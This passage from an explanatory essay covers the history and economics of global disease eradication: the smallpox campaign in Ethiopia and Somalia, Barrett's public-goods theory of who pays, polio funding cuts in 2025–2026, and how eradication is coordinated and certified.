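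The campaign started with 39 field staff and six Land Rovers. When they asked to borrow vehicles from the malaria programme's large reserve, the vehicles disappeared, and staff later learned that somebody had moved them to a remote desert depot. The teams still documented 13,447 cases in the first half of 1971, more than India had recorded in all of 1970. In parts of the south-west, so many villages were infected that the teams stopped trying to contain each outbreak separately. Instead, they worked out the outer limits of the epidemic and vaccinated around its edge.

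Willingness to be vaccinated varied by region. In the south, people left notes along trails asking for a visit, and some villages falsely reported outbreaks to attract a vaccination team. Many highlanders preferred variolation, which caused 12 per cent of the cases recorded in 1971.

The Ethiopian government's support for eradication stayed limited until 1975, partly because the only form of smallpox in the country, variola minor, killed about 2 per cent of patients. The form in India and Bangladesh killed 15 to 30 per cent. In Barrett's model, Ethiopia's government had a low b, the harm from infection, so it stood to gain less from elimination than India did. Other countries had more at stake in eliminating smallpox from Ethiopia than its own government did. Ethiopia paid about 8 per cent of the roughly $16 million spent there up to 1979, and the WHO and foreign governments paid the rest.

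Civil war, famine and flood hampered the work in Ethiopia throughout. After the 1974 revolution, the new government gave substantial help, and once Asia was free of smallpox the WHO could move more money and people to Ethiopia. The field force grew from 82 at the end of 1972 to 1,278 at the end of 1975, mostly local recruits, and helicopters carried teams over the worst terrain. Reported cases fell from 26,329 in 1971 to 3,935 in 1975. Ethiopia's last patient fell ill on 9 August 1976, after variolation.

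### Reinfection across borders

In March 1971 staff found an outbreak of 46 cases in Kenya that an Ethiopian cattle herder had started. Neighbouring countries' concern and the size of the epidemic alarmed Ethiopia's government, which then gave the programme somewhat more support. Later that year the virus reached Djibouti City, probably from Ethiopia, and caused 104 cases before it died out in February 1972. The authorities there vaccinated 117,000 people within a few months.

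Botswana was reinfected from South Africa just as South Africa was having its last cases. Smallpox also became endemic again in Iran and Iraq. Focused campaigns cleared all three countries by the end of 1973, but Bangladesh, which refugees had reinfected, still had the disease. Reinfection was therefore a setback that could be reversed, provided that the country reported it and let teams in.

### Somalia

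Somalia had been free of endemic smallpox for 14 years and by the end of 1974 had recorded nearly 3.5 million vaccinations, about one per inhabitant. But *Somalia and Djibouti*, a chapter of the official history, puts coverage among the southern nomads at 10 to 20 per cent. Between 1972 and February 1976 the government reported 38 imported cases and claimed that only four other people had caught the disease from them. WHO staff did not believe that the disease had spread so little. In February 1976 Henderson wrote that the memory of Botswana was "too fresh".

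Smallpox became endemic in Somalia again that year, and officials hid it. Somalia was close to war with Ethiopia over the Ogaden desert, and each country's staff doubted the other's programme. Somali staff hoped to contain the outbreaks and avoid the stigma of being the last infected country, so they did not send specimens to the WHO until September. By then the disease had reached Mogadishu, and Henderson had written that the WHO hoped to announce the world's last case. Somali border police had also detained a WHO adviser from the Ethiopian programme, who convinced officials in Mogadishu that Ethiopia's campaign was better than they had thought.

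Somalia continued to conceal cases. The first five acknowledged patients said that they had caught the disease in Ethiopia, so more than 160 people searched the Ethiopian desert repeatedly for six months and found nothing. Somalia registered 34 hospital cases for 1976, but an unofficial hospital register, which the WHO saw only in 1978, showed more than 500.

The health minister of Somalia, the last country with smallpox, also demanded at least $2 million before he would allow a national search, for which the WHO had budgeted $350,000. The WHO did not have $2 million to spend on smallpox, and in January 1977 Somalia agreed to a search for $350,000. After the search revealed a large epidemic, the WHO spent $2.2 million in Somalia in 1977 alone.

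On 18 May the government declared the epidemic a disaster, which allowed the United Nations to appeal for emergency aid. Two airlines had stopped delivering goods for fear of war, so Canada, Sweden and Britain organised an airlift. By mid-June more than 3,000 Somali staff and 23 epidemiologists were at work. Nomads moved in bands of 30 to 40 people, and teams of two walked 50 to 150 kilometres across the desert to find them. Villagers still hid cases. A Sudanese health worker who suspected this deliberately drove his car into deep mud, and four people with smallpox were in the crowd that came to pull it out.

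Containment alone was unreliable here because the mild disease could persist for three months or more in a band of fewer than 100 people. Search teams so vaccinated wherever they went, and by September 1977 at least 90 per cent of people surveyed in the south had vaccination scars. The country recorded 3,229 cases that year.

The last endemic case of smallpox was Ali Maow Maalin, who fell ill in the port of Merca on 26 October. *The world's last endemic case of smallpox* (Deria, Jezek and colleagues, 1980) found that he had spent no more than 15 minutes with two patients, and that the staff who handled those cases had not identified him as a contact. Of the people he then exposed, 41 had not been vaccinated in the previous three years.

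### How close the campaign came to failing

The campaign's leaders thought they had succeeded narrowly. Barrett quotes their judgement that the issue was often "favourably decided by fortuitous and unpredictable political developments", with barely enough resources. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* quotes them as saying that success was "never a certainty", even in the years just before the last cases. But they may have been inclined to make the struggle sound harder than it was, because they were judging their own work. Five people wrote the official history, *Smallpox and its Eradication*. Frank Fenner had chaired the commission that certified eradication, and the other four, including Henderson, had worked in the campaign.

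Chance helped end smallpox in the Horn of Africa and Yemen. The WHO got into Ethiopia because a minister was abroad and a hospital director knew the Emperor. The WHO expected Yemen to be very difficult, but the last known cases there occurred just before mass vaccination began in 1969, apparently because an earlier epidemic and variolation had left too few people for the virus to infect. If Ali Maow Maalin, the last known person to catch smallpox naturally, had infected even a few of his contacts in Somalia in 1977, the epidemic might have continued through a war zone.

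The campaign recovered from repeated setbacks, including wars, famines and the concealment of cases in Somalia. One reason is that eliminating the disease in one country freed people and money for the next. Ciro de Quadros went from Brazil's programme to Ethiopia's, and veterans of India's went to Somalia. The WHO had also kept asking to visit Ethiopia for almost three years, so it was ready when someone finally agreed.

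The leaders' complaint about resources is easier to confirm than their remarks about luck. In March 1971, Ethiopia's 39 field workers were finding half of all smallpox cases reported in the world, and they had six vehicles of their own to cover one of Africa's largest countries. A campaign with more money could have sent more people sooner and would have depended less on luck.

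## Who paid for the countries that could not

In its last years, the smallpox campaign provided foreign staff, helicopters and airlifts to countries that could not have paid for them. Much of the money came from governments whose countries no longer had the disease. They had a selfish reason to contribute, because eradication would let them stop vaccinating their own people.

### What smallpox cost countries that did not have it

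The industrialised countries were free of endemic smallpox by the 1950s, but they went on vaccinating because travellers kept bringing the virus back. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the WHO's official history, gives the costs for the United States in 1968. Americans received 5.6 million first vaccinations and 8.6 million repeats at about $6.50 each, compared with about 10 cents in poor countries. Complications sent 8,024 people to a doctor and killed nine. Lost working days, port inspections and delays to ships brought the year's total to about $150 million, or 75 cents per person.

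This yearly expense could end only if the remaining countries eliminated the disease. Barrett therefore treats paying towards eradication as an investment, and paying for measles control abroad as aid. The investment can be fairly small, because poor countries already spend something on control for their own sake and rich countries need only cover the rest of the cost.

Barrett's 2004 paper puts the yearly benefit of smallpox eradication at $1.35 billion, a figure from the official history. About $350 million of this is what industrialised countries spent on protecting themselves. The other $1 billion is the loss to developing countries, nearly all of it the lost output of people who died. The official history values each death at about $825, which is what the average victim would have earned in future minus what they would have consumed. Most people would pay far more than that to avoid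 dying, so the $1.35 billion is probably a large underestimate.

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, savings of $1.35 billion a year for ever are worth $45 billion today, 450 times the roughly $100 million of international money spent on the campaign. For the United States alone, savings of $150 million a year are worth $5 billion, so it would have gained 50 times its outlay even if it had paid the whole international bill.

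For the world as a whole, Barrett's 2007 paper gives a ratio above 400 to 1, which fits the 2004 sum. Barrett's 2003 paper gives about 90 to 1, also from the official history's figures, but does not show the calculation. The likeliest explanation is that the 2003 paper counts more costs and discounts the future more heavily. The countries where smallpox was endemic spent about $200 million themselves. Adding that brings the cost to $300 million and the ratio down to 150 to 1, and a discount rate of 5 per cent then gives exactly 90 to 1.

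| Whose benefits | Yearly benefit | Cost counted | Discount rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world | $1.35 billion | $100 million, international money only | 3% | 450 to 1 |
| The world | $1.35 billion | $300 million, including endemic countries' spending | 3% | 150 to 1 |
| The world | $1.35 billion | $300 million, including endemic countries' spending | 5% | 90 to 1 |
| The United States | $150 million | $100 million, international money only | 3% | 50 to 1 |
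| The United States | $150 million | $300 million, including endemic countries' spending | 5% | 10 to 1 |

Whether to count the $200 million depends on whether the endemic countries would have spent it anyway. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, an article on what malaria campaigners can learn from smallpox, quotes Henderson as saying that, with few exceptions, these countries spent little more on eradication than they had been spending on control. The official history's figures support him. It estimates that developing countries vaccinated about a fifth of their people each year, which at 10 cents per vaccination would have cost the endemic countries about $22 million in 1967. The eradication programme cost them less, about $15 million a year on average.

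All these ratios also leave out the delay between paying and benefiting. If a donor had paid the full $100 million at the start and nobody had benefited until ten years later, the ratio of 450 would fall to about 335. But even in the least favourable row of the table, where the United States pays every country's costs and counts only its own savings, the gain is ten times the outlay.

### How the bill was divided

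The official history of smallpox eradication puts total spending from 1967 to 1979 at about $298 million, or $23 million a year. The endemic countries paid about 67 per cent, an estimate based on good accounts from Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India and Indonesia and patchier ones from elsewhere. Of the $98 million in international money, $33.6 million came from the WHO's regular budget, $37.6 million from its voluntary fund, $24.3 million directly from individual governments, and the rest from other UN bodies.

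The foreign third mattered more than its size suggests because it paid for things that national budgets did not. In many endemic countries, health workers had salaries but hardly any money for travel. Their allowances were small and late, and the petrol ration often lasted only a few days each month. The WHO therefore advanced cash to its advisers and to senior national staff, who had to account for it before they could have more. They spent it on things such as isolating patients and rewarding people who reported cases. In India, some of it went to beggar families with smallpox so that they could stay in isolation. With a little extra cash, a government could get much more work from the thousands of vaccinators it was already paying.

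Money alone did not solve the shortage of working vehicles at most health ministries. A foreign-made vehicle usually took 12 to 18 months to arrive, but staff could rarely predict their needs more than six months ahead. According to the official history, the campaign would have done better with a reserve fleet.

### Why the money was slow to come

The World Health Assembly voted for smallpox eradication in 1959 without opposition but provided no special funds. In 1966 the WHO's Director-General estimated that the campaign would need $4.85 million a year in international assistance for ten years, and he asked for $2.4 million of that in the WHO's 1967 budget. According to Barrett, the request came to about $50,000 for each country that needed a programme, and the Assembly approved it by two votes.

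Donors were no more generous afterwards. Barrett quotes Henderson's recollection that all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the campaign's first seven years. That figure excludes vaccine and other help in kind, including the Soviet Union's large donations. In 1968, the United States alone spent about $150 million on protecting itself against smallpox. It became the campaign's largest contributor, but the campaign covered its needs only after other countries, especially Sweden, stepped in. The final international cost was about twice the 1966 estimate. According to an estimate in the official history, the United States saves as much every 26 days as it gave to the campaign in total.

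Barrett's theory predicts that somebody will pay. Suppose the campaign needs $100 million and one donor, the United States, would gain more than that on its own. If nobody else gives, the United States does best to pay the full amount. If Sweden and others give $40 million, it does best to pay the remaining $60 million. Many divisions of the bill are Nash equilibria, and in all of them the campaign is funded. The theory does not predict which division will occur, so each government can hope that another will pay. Global Policy summarises Barrett's 2007 argument in this way. His 2004 paper describes a second motive for holding back, the belief that countries which share the benefits ought to share the cost. A government with that belief may hold back even when paying the whole bill would be in its interest.

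Yet free riding is a weak explanation for such a long delay. On Barrett's figures, each year of delay cost the United States another $150 million, more than the entire $100 million international bill that it might have avoided by holding out. Doubts about success do not explain much either. With $5 billion at stake, paying the full bill was worthwhile if it raised the chance of eradication by more than two percentage points. Some aid agencies did not make that calculation and instead adopted a policy, after the malaria campaign failed, of not funding another eradication effort.

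Eradicating smallpox saved money for patients, employers, shipping companies and health departments by avoiding vaccinations, lost working days and ship delays, but the cost fell on foreign aid budgets. A saving of seventy-five cents a year gave no voter a reason to write to a congressman. The official history says that patients thank and vote for politicians who provide treatment, whereas prevention produces only statistics. Governments and donors also planned in blocks of three to five years, and in most countries interest in smallpox faded after five or six years, about half the time the campaign took.

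### Polio: Rotary, the Gates Foundation and governments

The polio campaign set out to solve this political problem. Barrett lists three differences from the smallpox campaign: private donors reduced the bill for governments, the same organisations pressed their own governments to give, and the campaign raised money professionally. Rotary International, a worldwide association of service clubs that pioneered the polio campaign, both donated and lobbied. Its members live in many of the donor countries and could lobby for a cause that otherwise had no lobby.

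The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Donors & Financing* reports that donors have contributed more than $21 billion since 1988. That is over 200 times the international money spent on smallpox, and inflation accounts for only part of the difference. Countries with polio also paid. Barrett reported in 2004 that even the poorest covered between a quarter and a half of the cost of local work.

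The campaign was still often short of money. In early 2003, for the first time since 1999, it cancelled or postponed work for lack of funds. *Polio health economics*, a review of the campaign's costs and benefits, explains that before 2012 the GPEI budgeted for short periods, often a single year, based largely on what it expected donors to give. Repeated gaps led it to adopt multi-year plans from 2013, and it began to hold large pledging events. According to GPEI's *Mohamed Bin Zayed Foundation for Humanity to host global pledging moment* (2025), summits in Abu Dhabi in 2013 and 2019 together raised $6.6 billion.

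Each missed deadline has made the campaign more expensive and delayed the savings. A 2010 analysis estimated net benefits of $42–47 billion if polio was eradicated by 2012. In October 2024 the GPEI's board postponed its targets again, to the end of 2027 for wild poliovirus and the end of 2029 for the most common vaccine-derived type. The budget for the period starting in 2022 rose from $4.8 billion to $6.9 billion. *Challenges to global measles eradication* reports that polio's cost overruns have discouraged donors from fully supporting a campaign against measles.

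### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The polio campaign entered 2025 with a funding shortfall that soon reached $2.4 billion for the years to 2029, then fell to about $1.7 billion by July. In October, *Global polio coalition braces for 30% budget cut* (Jerving, 2025) reported that the GPEI would spend $786 million in 2026, down from $1.1 billion in 2025. *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* (Rigby, 2025) attributed the shortfall largely to cuts to foreign aid led by the United States.

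The GPEI action plan for 2026 spreads the cut unevenly, reducing spending by 18 per cent in Afghanistan and Pakistan, the two endemic countries, and by 26 per cent on responses to outbreaks elsewhere. Outside the endemic countries, funding for surveillance, the testing and reporting that shows where the virus is, falls by 34 per cent, and the campaign will stop supporting it altogether in polio-free countries. This puts money where the virus is now, but the plan warns that outbreaks could be found later and spread further, including to places that have long been free of polio. It is hard to save money on a weakest-link good, because a country that needs no help this year can become the weak link next year.

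In December 2025 donors met in Abu Dhabi and announced $1.9 billion. GPEI's *Investing in Humanity* (2025) lists the pledges:

| Donor | Pledge ($ million) | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | 1,200 | $800 million new; the rest announced in 2022 and June 2025 |
| Rotary International | 450 | $150 million from Rotary, $300 million in matching money from the Gates Foundation |
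| Pakistan | 154.3 | Spending on its own programme, 2026–2029 |
| Mohamed bin Zayed Foundation for Humanity | 140 | |
| Bloomberg Philanthropies | 100 | $60 million new |
| Germany | 61.6 | 2025 contribution and 2026 pledge |
| United States | 46.4 | Money from the 2025 fiscal year |
| Japan, Luxembourg and an Islamic food charity | 13.2 | |
| Total, counting the matching money once | 1,865.5 | |

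About a third of the total was money the GPEI had already counted. The remaining $1,249.6 million reduced the funding gap from roughly $1.7 billion to $439.4 million. The Gates Foundation adds two dollars for each one Rotary's members raise, up to $50 million a year, which gives them a reason to keep collecting.

Private donors supplied about 85 per cent of the total. The four donor governments on the list, Germany, the United States, Japan and Luxembourg, together pledged $117 million, less than Pakistan is to spend on its own programme. That sum exaggerates the governments' retreat, because Canada and Saudi Arabia had made multi-year pledges in 2024 and did not announce them again. Saudi Arabia provided $500 million in early 2025. *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed* (Memish and Ahmed, 2026), co-written by the head of the WHO's polio work, describes the country as one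 of the largest contributors in the programme's history. Some governments have since increased their grants. Japan raised its yearly grant for Pakistan's vaccine from $3.5 million to $4.3 million, enough for more than 28 million doses in 2027 (Arab News, *Japan announces $4.3 million grant for Pakistan's anti-polio campaign*, 2026).

Britain was not on the Abu Dhabi list. In March 2026 its government announced that it would withdraw all its funding from the GPEI, which it had supported since 1988, according to UK Fundraising's *Charity calls for government funding action as poliovirus detected again* (2026). The decision was part of a new foreign aid budget. The government was cutting aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income to spend more on defence, according to the Russian news site The Insider. About a week after the announcement, laboratories found vaccine-derived poliovirus in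 London's sewage, the tenth detection in Britain since 2024. Cooper, a British MP, criticises the decision in *The fight against polio is almost won*, noting that the new budget promised more help to fragile and war-torn states, where polio survives. The decision still stood in late October, when Levin (2026) reported in *UK withdrawal from polio eradication funding risks reversing decades of progress* that a group of doctors had warned about its effects.

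The American position is less clear. In early 2025, while the United States was leaving the WHO, the State Department ended a polio grant to UNICEF, the UN children's agency. A WHO official then said that $133 million the campaign had expected from the United States that year was missing, according to TRT World's *WHO warns US cuts may delay polio eradication*. In October, Jerving reported that American polio funding had held steady so far. ARY News' *Global leaders commit $1.9 billion to eradicate polio amid funding cuts* reported in December that future funding was not yet final, and the GPEI had already received the $46.4 million on the Abu Dhabi list that year. The United States had therefore neither ended its support nor promised any for the years to 2029. In October 2026 the WHO's director for Africa thanked polio donors including Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates, but did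 not name the United States or Britain. This omission is weak evidence about American funding, since the United States no longer belonged to the WHO.

The Abu Dhabi pledges have not made up for the cuts. In his October message, the same director said that shortages were forcing African countries to limit vaccination campaigns to the areas at highest risk. Ake (2026) reports in *168 Million Children Vaccinated as WHO Harps on Funding Shortfalls* that extra rounds of vaccination against an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had no funding.

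### Did the theory fail, or its assumptions?

The theory correctly predicted that the smallpox campaign would find enough money and that countries with large gains from eradication would provide it. But it wrongly assumed that a government acts on its country's total gains and losses. If anyone in Washington had been responsible for both the $150 million a year and the aid budget, the campaign probably would not have had to wait for Sweden to contribute.

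Polio is a harder test, because donors' reluctance may be more reasonable. Barrett puts American savings from ending polio vaccination at $230 million a year, which is worth about $7.7 billion at a 3 per cent discount rate. When he wrote, the campaign was $130 million short for 2004–05, and filling that gap was worthwhile for the United States if it raised the chance of success by about two percentage points, as with smallpox. To justify filling the $1.7 billion gap in 2025, the chance of success would have had to rise by 22 points. The $230 million estimate dates from 1998, so today's savings would probably be larger in dollars, but they could not start for several years.

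It is uncertain how far extra money would raise the chance of eradicating polio. In Bloomberg's *Bill Gates Says World Near Ending Polio as Funding Gap Narrows* (2025), Gates sees "a reasonable chance of success, not a guarantee". The authorities in Afghanistan have not allowed house-to-house vaccination since late 2024, and a larger budget would not by itself change that.

The dividend is also in doubt because it depends on ending vaccination. The United States and many other rich countries already use the injected vaccine, which contains no live virus, and a government that plans to keep using it after eradication will not save the $230 million. For such a government, paying for polio vaccination in Afghanistan would be more like paying for measles control there. The donor would still gain something, since fewer travellers would bring the virus home, but the payment would be mainly aid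 and would compete with every other use of a shrinking aid budget. This happened in Britain, and the theory explains it reasonably well.

Barrett's theory considers only countries, but the Gates Foundation and Rotary clubs now supply much of the money for polio eradication, and neither saves money when a government stops vaccinating. In early 2025 a Gates Foundation spokesperson repeated that no foundation could fill the gap left by the United States. By December, $800 million in new money from the foundation made up nearly two thirds of the amount raised to reduce the shortfall. This kept the campaign going, but it may also have made it easier for governments to leave. Britain withdrew three months after the pledging event in Abu Dhabi, though it was cutting aid across the board and might well have withdrawn anyway.

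## Who coordinated and how progress was checked

Donors and countries with the disease both spent money in the hope that all the others would finish the work. A government could not see for itself whether another was vaccinating in earnest, so the campaigns had to provide a shared goal and a case count that everyone trusted.

### A goal, a date and one body keeping count

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling reported asking people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York without talking beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. The station's main advantage was that the stranger would probably think of it too. Economists call such an answer a focal point. A goal, date or organisation can also be a focal point if it lets many parties expect the same behaviour of one another. In a coordination game, where each country will eliminate a disease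 if it expects the others to, a good focal point may be all the countries still need.

Both campaigns began with a resolution of the World Health Assembly, in which every member state has one vote. A government can vote for a resolution without giving anything up, so the vote is weak evidence of what it will do. The Assembly endorsed smallpox eradication without opposition, for example, but later almost refused to fund it. Still, a resolution sets a shared goal for countries, and a health minister can cite it when asking a finance minister for funds.

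The goal for smallpox was zero cases in every country, so governments did not have to negotiate a separate target for each country, as they do when they agree to cut emissions. A claim to have reached zero is also easy to disprove, because one doctor with one confirmed patient can do it, whereas it takes a survey to show that a country has missed a target of 90 per cent vaccination coverage.

A target date discourages each government from waiting for the others. The smallpox plan allowed ten years from January 1967, and the last endemic case came ten months after that deadline. The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* describes a United Nations programme that began in 1994 and met its goal of ending transmission of rinderpest, a cattle disease, by 2010. The polio campaign has repeatedly missed its target dates. *The effects of polio eradication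 efforts on health systems* (Rodriguez, Neel and colleagues, 2021) reports that this has frustrated both governments and the people who run vaccination campaigns. It also cites earlier criticism of a "culture of optimism", in which the GPEI always presented eradication as close and avoided discussing the hardest problems. When the date keeps moving by two or three years, governments can no longer use it to judge when the others will finish.

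The WHO collected and regularly published smallpox case reports, so each government could follow its neighbours' progress. The GPEI does the same for polio. An outside body was necessary because neighbouring governments often did not believe one another, as with Somalia and Ethiopia in 1976.

### Recommending without compelling

Neither campaign rested on a treaty with penalties. World Health Assembly resolutions are recommendations. The International Health Regulations, which the Assembly adopted under its power to make rules against the international spread of disease, do bind states, but they contain no penalties and define the WHO Director-General's emergency advice as non-binding. A government that ignored the WHO faced little more than further requests and the publication of its cases. Ethiopia's health ministry, for example, kept smallpox staff out for nearly three years.

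A Global Policy essay attributes the shortage of money for smallpox eradication partly to the lack of a global institution that could punish a country for leaving the cost to others. The essay adds that strong public opinion could do much the same job if voters pressed their governments to help. Rotary has created some of this pressure for polio eradication, but smallpox had no equivalent.

Barrett's 2003 paper says that eradication will "sometimes" require strong global institutions. The New Republic quotes this claim but concludes from the paper that such institutions are probably necessary. Barrett was referring to diseases whose elimination would leave the last infected country worse off, and smallpox was not one of them. Smallpox eradication needed a body to organise vaccine, staff and information, which the WHO could do without any power to compel countries.

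Individual countries had one means of pressure, control of their own borders. Many admitted only travellers with a certificate of smallpox vaccination. They did this to protect themselves, and it did not make any government vaccinate its villages. However, the same kind of certificate later became the main tool of the polio emergency.

### Why Cold War rivals backed the same campaign

The Soviet Union left the WHO in 1949 to protest American influence and returned in 1956. In 1958, at its first World Health Assembly after returning, its deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov proposed that the world eradicate smallpox. He quoted Thomas Jefferson, argued that compulsory vaccination could eradicate the disease in five years, and promised freeze-dried vaccine every year. These details come from *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study of Soviet-American cooperation by two Washington research institutes,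 the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Brookings.

The Soviet government supported smallpox eradication for practical reasons as well as for prestige. It had eliminated the disease at home by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year, many from India and Pakistan. Between 1958 and 1979 it donated 1.4 billion doses of vaccine.

The United States at first gave the programme little support, because American officials regarded it as a Soviet project and feared that it would compete with malaria eradication, which they were financing. In May 1965 President Lyndon Johnson announced American support for worldwide smallpox eradication. He wanted to improve the country's image during the Vietnam War and to win influence in newly independent states. From 1967 the CDC helped 20 countries in West and Central Africa, all of which had eliminated the disease by 1970.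 The United States also sent the WHO more than 100 technical staff, including Donald Henderson, who ran the campaign while the CDC continued to pay his salary.

The two governments could share the goal largely because it did not affect the balance of power between them. Neither had to give up a weapon, an industry or an ally, and neither could use a world without smallpox against the other. One contributed mostly vaccine and the other mostly money and staff, so each could claim credit in the developing countries where they were competing for influence. Both had already eliminated the disease at home, so most of the inspection took place in other countries, and neither had to open its territory to the other's experts in a way its military might have resisted.

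Working through the WHO removed some of the remaining friction. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, had described the appeal of such an arrangement in 1957: "we then get credit for practicing altruism instead of power politics." Soviet officials objected to an American director, then told Henderson that they had checked on him and trusted him. When some Soviet vaccine was found to be ineffective, he raised it privately with his Soviet counterparts, who fixed the problem. When Soviet officials wanted more of their own people in the programme, he went to Moscow to help choose them.

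*Smallpox Eradication* belongs to a project that looks for precedents for cooperation between the United States and China, and it stresses the successes. Its account also shows that US-Soviet rivalry delayed the work. Nearly nine years passed between Zhdanov's proposal and the start of the intensified campaign, partly because the United States, the country best able to pay, did not want to support a rival's idea. Johnson changed course when competition with the Soviet Union gave him a reason to join, which the WHO could not have arranged.

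### How the WHO checked that smallpox was gone

A country that stopped reporting cases might have eliminated smallpox or merely stopped looking. The WHO therefore required at least two years without a case, during which staff kept searching.

Searchers sent samples from suspicious rashes to laboratories, and most of the rashes turned out to be chickenpox. They also checked small children's faces for pockmarks, because scars on a child born after the last recorded case would have shown that an outbreak had been missed.

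Campaign staff also paid people to report smallpox cases. India raised its reward from 50 rupees to 1,000 as cases became rarer, and in 1978 the WHO offered $1,000 to anyone in the world who reported a confirmed case. These rewards gave villagers a reason to report cases even where local officials wanted them kept quiet. The worldwide offer produced many rumours, but staff investigated them and found no smallpox.

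Each country then wrote up its evidence, and a commission of outside experts came to test it. The members read the records, visited places they chose themselves and asked people there what they had seen. If they were not satisfied, the country had to search further. By 1979 the WHO had obtained such evidence, through visiting commissions or other reviews, for 79 countries where a hidden outbreak seemed possible. A global commission under Frank Fenner certified eradication that December.

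Two years was a long time for smallpox to spread unnoticed. People who caught it typically fell ill about two and a half weeks after the person who had infected them, so two years of hidden spread would have taken around 40 successive rounds of infection, nearly all causing a rash and none reported. That was conceivable among small groups of nomads with the mild form of the disease, which is why searchers spent so much effort in the Horn of Africa.

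### Looking for a virus that seldom shows

Staff search for polio by looking for children with sudden limp weakness in an arm or leg, called acute flaccid paralysis, and testing whether polio caused it. They cannot find it by asking villagers who is ill, because polio paralyses so few of the people it infects.

Other conditions also cause this kind of paralysis, including Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. So some children become paralysed every year in any large country, even one without polio. The WHO uses these cases to measure how well health workers are looking for polio. Each year, it expects a country to find at least one non-polio case for every 100,000 children under 15, or at least two where the virus is endemic. Health workers take two stool samples from each paralysed child, at least a day apart and within two weeks of the start of the paralysis,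 and send them to a laboratory.

A country with 20 million children under 15 should find at least 200 paralysed children a year who do not have polio. If it finds 200 and none carries the virus, that is good evidence that polio is absent. If it finds only 30, its health workers are missing most paralysed children and would probably miss one with polio too. African laboratories tested more than 100,000 polio samples in 2025, over 90 per cent of them on time, according to Ake, and the number of laboratories in the region that can read the virus's genetic code rose from two to four.

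Staff also collect sewage, because infected people shed the virus whether or not they feel ill. The *Statement of the forty-fourth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), from the panel that advises the WHO on polio's international spread, reports that Pakistan had 31 cases of wild polio in 2025 but 608 positive sewage samples. Karachi had no cases, yet the virus kept appearing in its sewage.

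Those samples contradicted official vaccination figures, which showed high coverage in Karachi. An audit then concluded that the programme's data was too optimistic and that the programme had missed enough children to explain the continuing spread. Sewage sampling works best where many people share drains, and a positive sample shows that somebody nearby was infected but not who.

A region can be certified free of wild polio after at least three years without the virus, if its countries' surveillance meets the standard. An independent commission in each region reviews the evidence country by country, and a global commission will certify the world once all six WHO regions have passed. Five have passed, and the sixth is the Eastern Mediterranean, which contains Afghanistan and Pakistan. According to a WHO report, that region's commission held its 39th meeting in September 2025 to review annual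 updates from polio-free countries. These countries have to keep sending evidence because the virus can return.

The three-year wait makes up for imperfect surveillance. Suppose the virus infects 2,000 people a year in a district and paralyses one in 200, and health workers find only one in ten of those paralysed. The chance that they find no polio is about 37 per cent over one year and about 5 per cent over three. But if health workers cannot enter the district and nobody leaves it for a clinic elsewhere, they will find no cases however long they wait.

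### Nigeria in 2016

Nigeria had gone about a year without a case of wild polio when the WHO removed it from the list of endemic countries in September 2015. In August 2016 laboratories confirmed the virus in two children from Borno, a north-eastern state where the armed group Boko Haram held territory. Two more cases followed.

Poliovirus changes as it spreads, by about 1 per cent a year in the stretch of genetic code that laboratories compare, so the difference between two samples shows roughly how long ago they had a common ancestor. The closest known relative of the Borno virus dated from 2011, so the virus had been spreading undetected for about five years in a country to which the campaign had given a great deal of money and attention.

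An official declaration that a country is free of the virus rests on people having looked for it for a certain time without finding it. The strength of that evidence depends on the worst-covered place, just as eradication depends on the least vaccinated one. The national rate of reported paralysis can look adequate even when one district reports nothing. Nigeria's figures could look adequate while part of Borno went unmonitored, because other districts reported enough cases to raise the average.

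The three-year rule partly succeeded in Nigeria. The country came off the endemic list after one year without a case but was not yet eligible for certification, so the rule prevented a mistaken certification. However, the lineage in Borno had gone undetected for more than three years, and if no health worker had noticed any of the four children, the commission might have certified Africa with the virus still there. The commission certified the region in August 2020, after four years without a case.

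The certificate covers only virus native to the region. In February 2022 Malawi confirmed polio in a girl who had become paralysed the previous November. Genetic tests linked her virus to a strain from Pakistan that laboratories had last detected about two years earlier. Africa kept its certified status because the virus had come from elsewhere, but the long gap between detections was another sign that polio could travel and spread unseen for many months.

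The WHO has a separate, quicker test for outbreaks. According to its January statement, a country that has had a case counts as no longer infected after 12 months without another, plus one month for laboratory work, or after all samples from those 12 months have tested negative, whichever takes longer. It then stays on a watch list for another year. Outside assessors also judge whether a country has responded well enough to close an outbreak. Pulse Ghana's *Ghana closes type 2 Polio outbreak as it marks World Polio Day* (2026) reports that Ghana and four other African countries passed in August 2026. Closing an outbreak does not guarantee that a country will stay free of the virus. Madagascar closed a type 1 outbreak in 2025, and Ake reports that the virus has since appeared there again.

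### Who runs the polio campaign and who criticises it

The WHO directed the smallpox campaign, whereas a partnership runs the polio campaign. Its members are the WHO, UNICEF, the CDC, Rotary International, the Gates Foundation and, since 2019, Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries. The WHO made most operational decisions until 2012, when the partners began to share them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that this led to many more meetings and conference calls, which may have slowed the campaign. The partners they interviewed still thought the change was worthwhile because it made roles clearer and let partners hold one another to account.

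The Polio Oversight Board, made up mainly of the heads of the partner organisations, now makes the main decisions. Donors can also have a say. Saudi Arabia, for example, has a representative on the board, and a delegation from the board visited Afghanistan and Pakistan in July 2026, as Memish and Ahmed describe. Governments of countries with polio supply much of the staff but have less control than this might suggest. Rodriguez and colleagues report problems with national ownership, including ownership of data, where outsiders pay for the programme.

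The GPEI depends on donors, which gives it a reason to sound optimistic. In 2010 the Assembly asked for an Independent Monitoring Board to judge progress and publish its findings. The board was a small panel of outside experts led by Liam Donaldson, formerly England's chief medical officer. It bluntly named countries that were falling behind, calling Pakistan's programme a disaster in October 2014, and it also criticised the GPEI itself.

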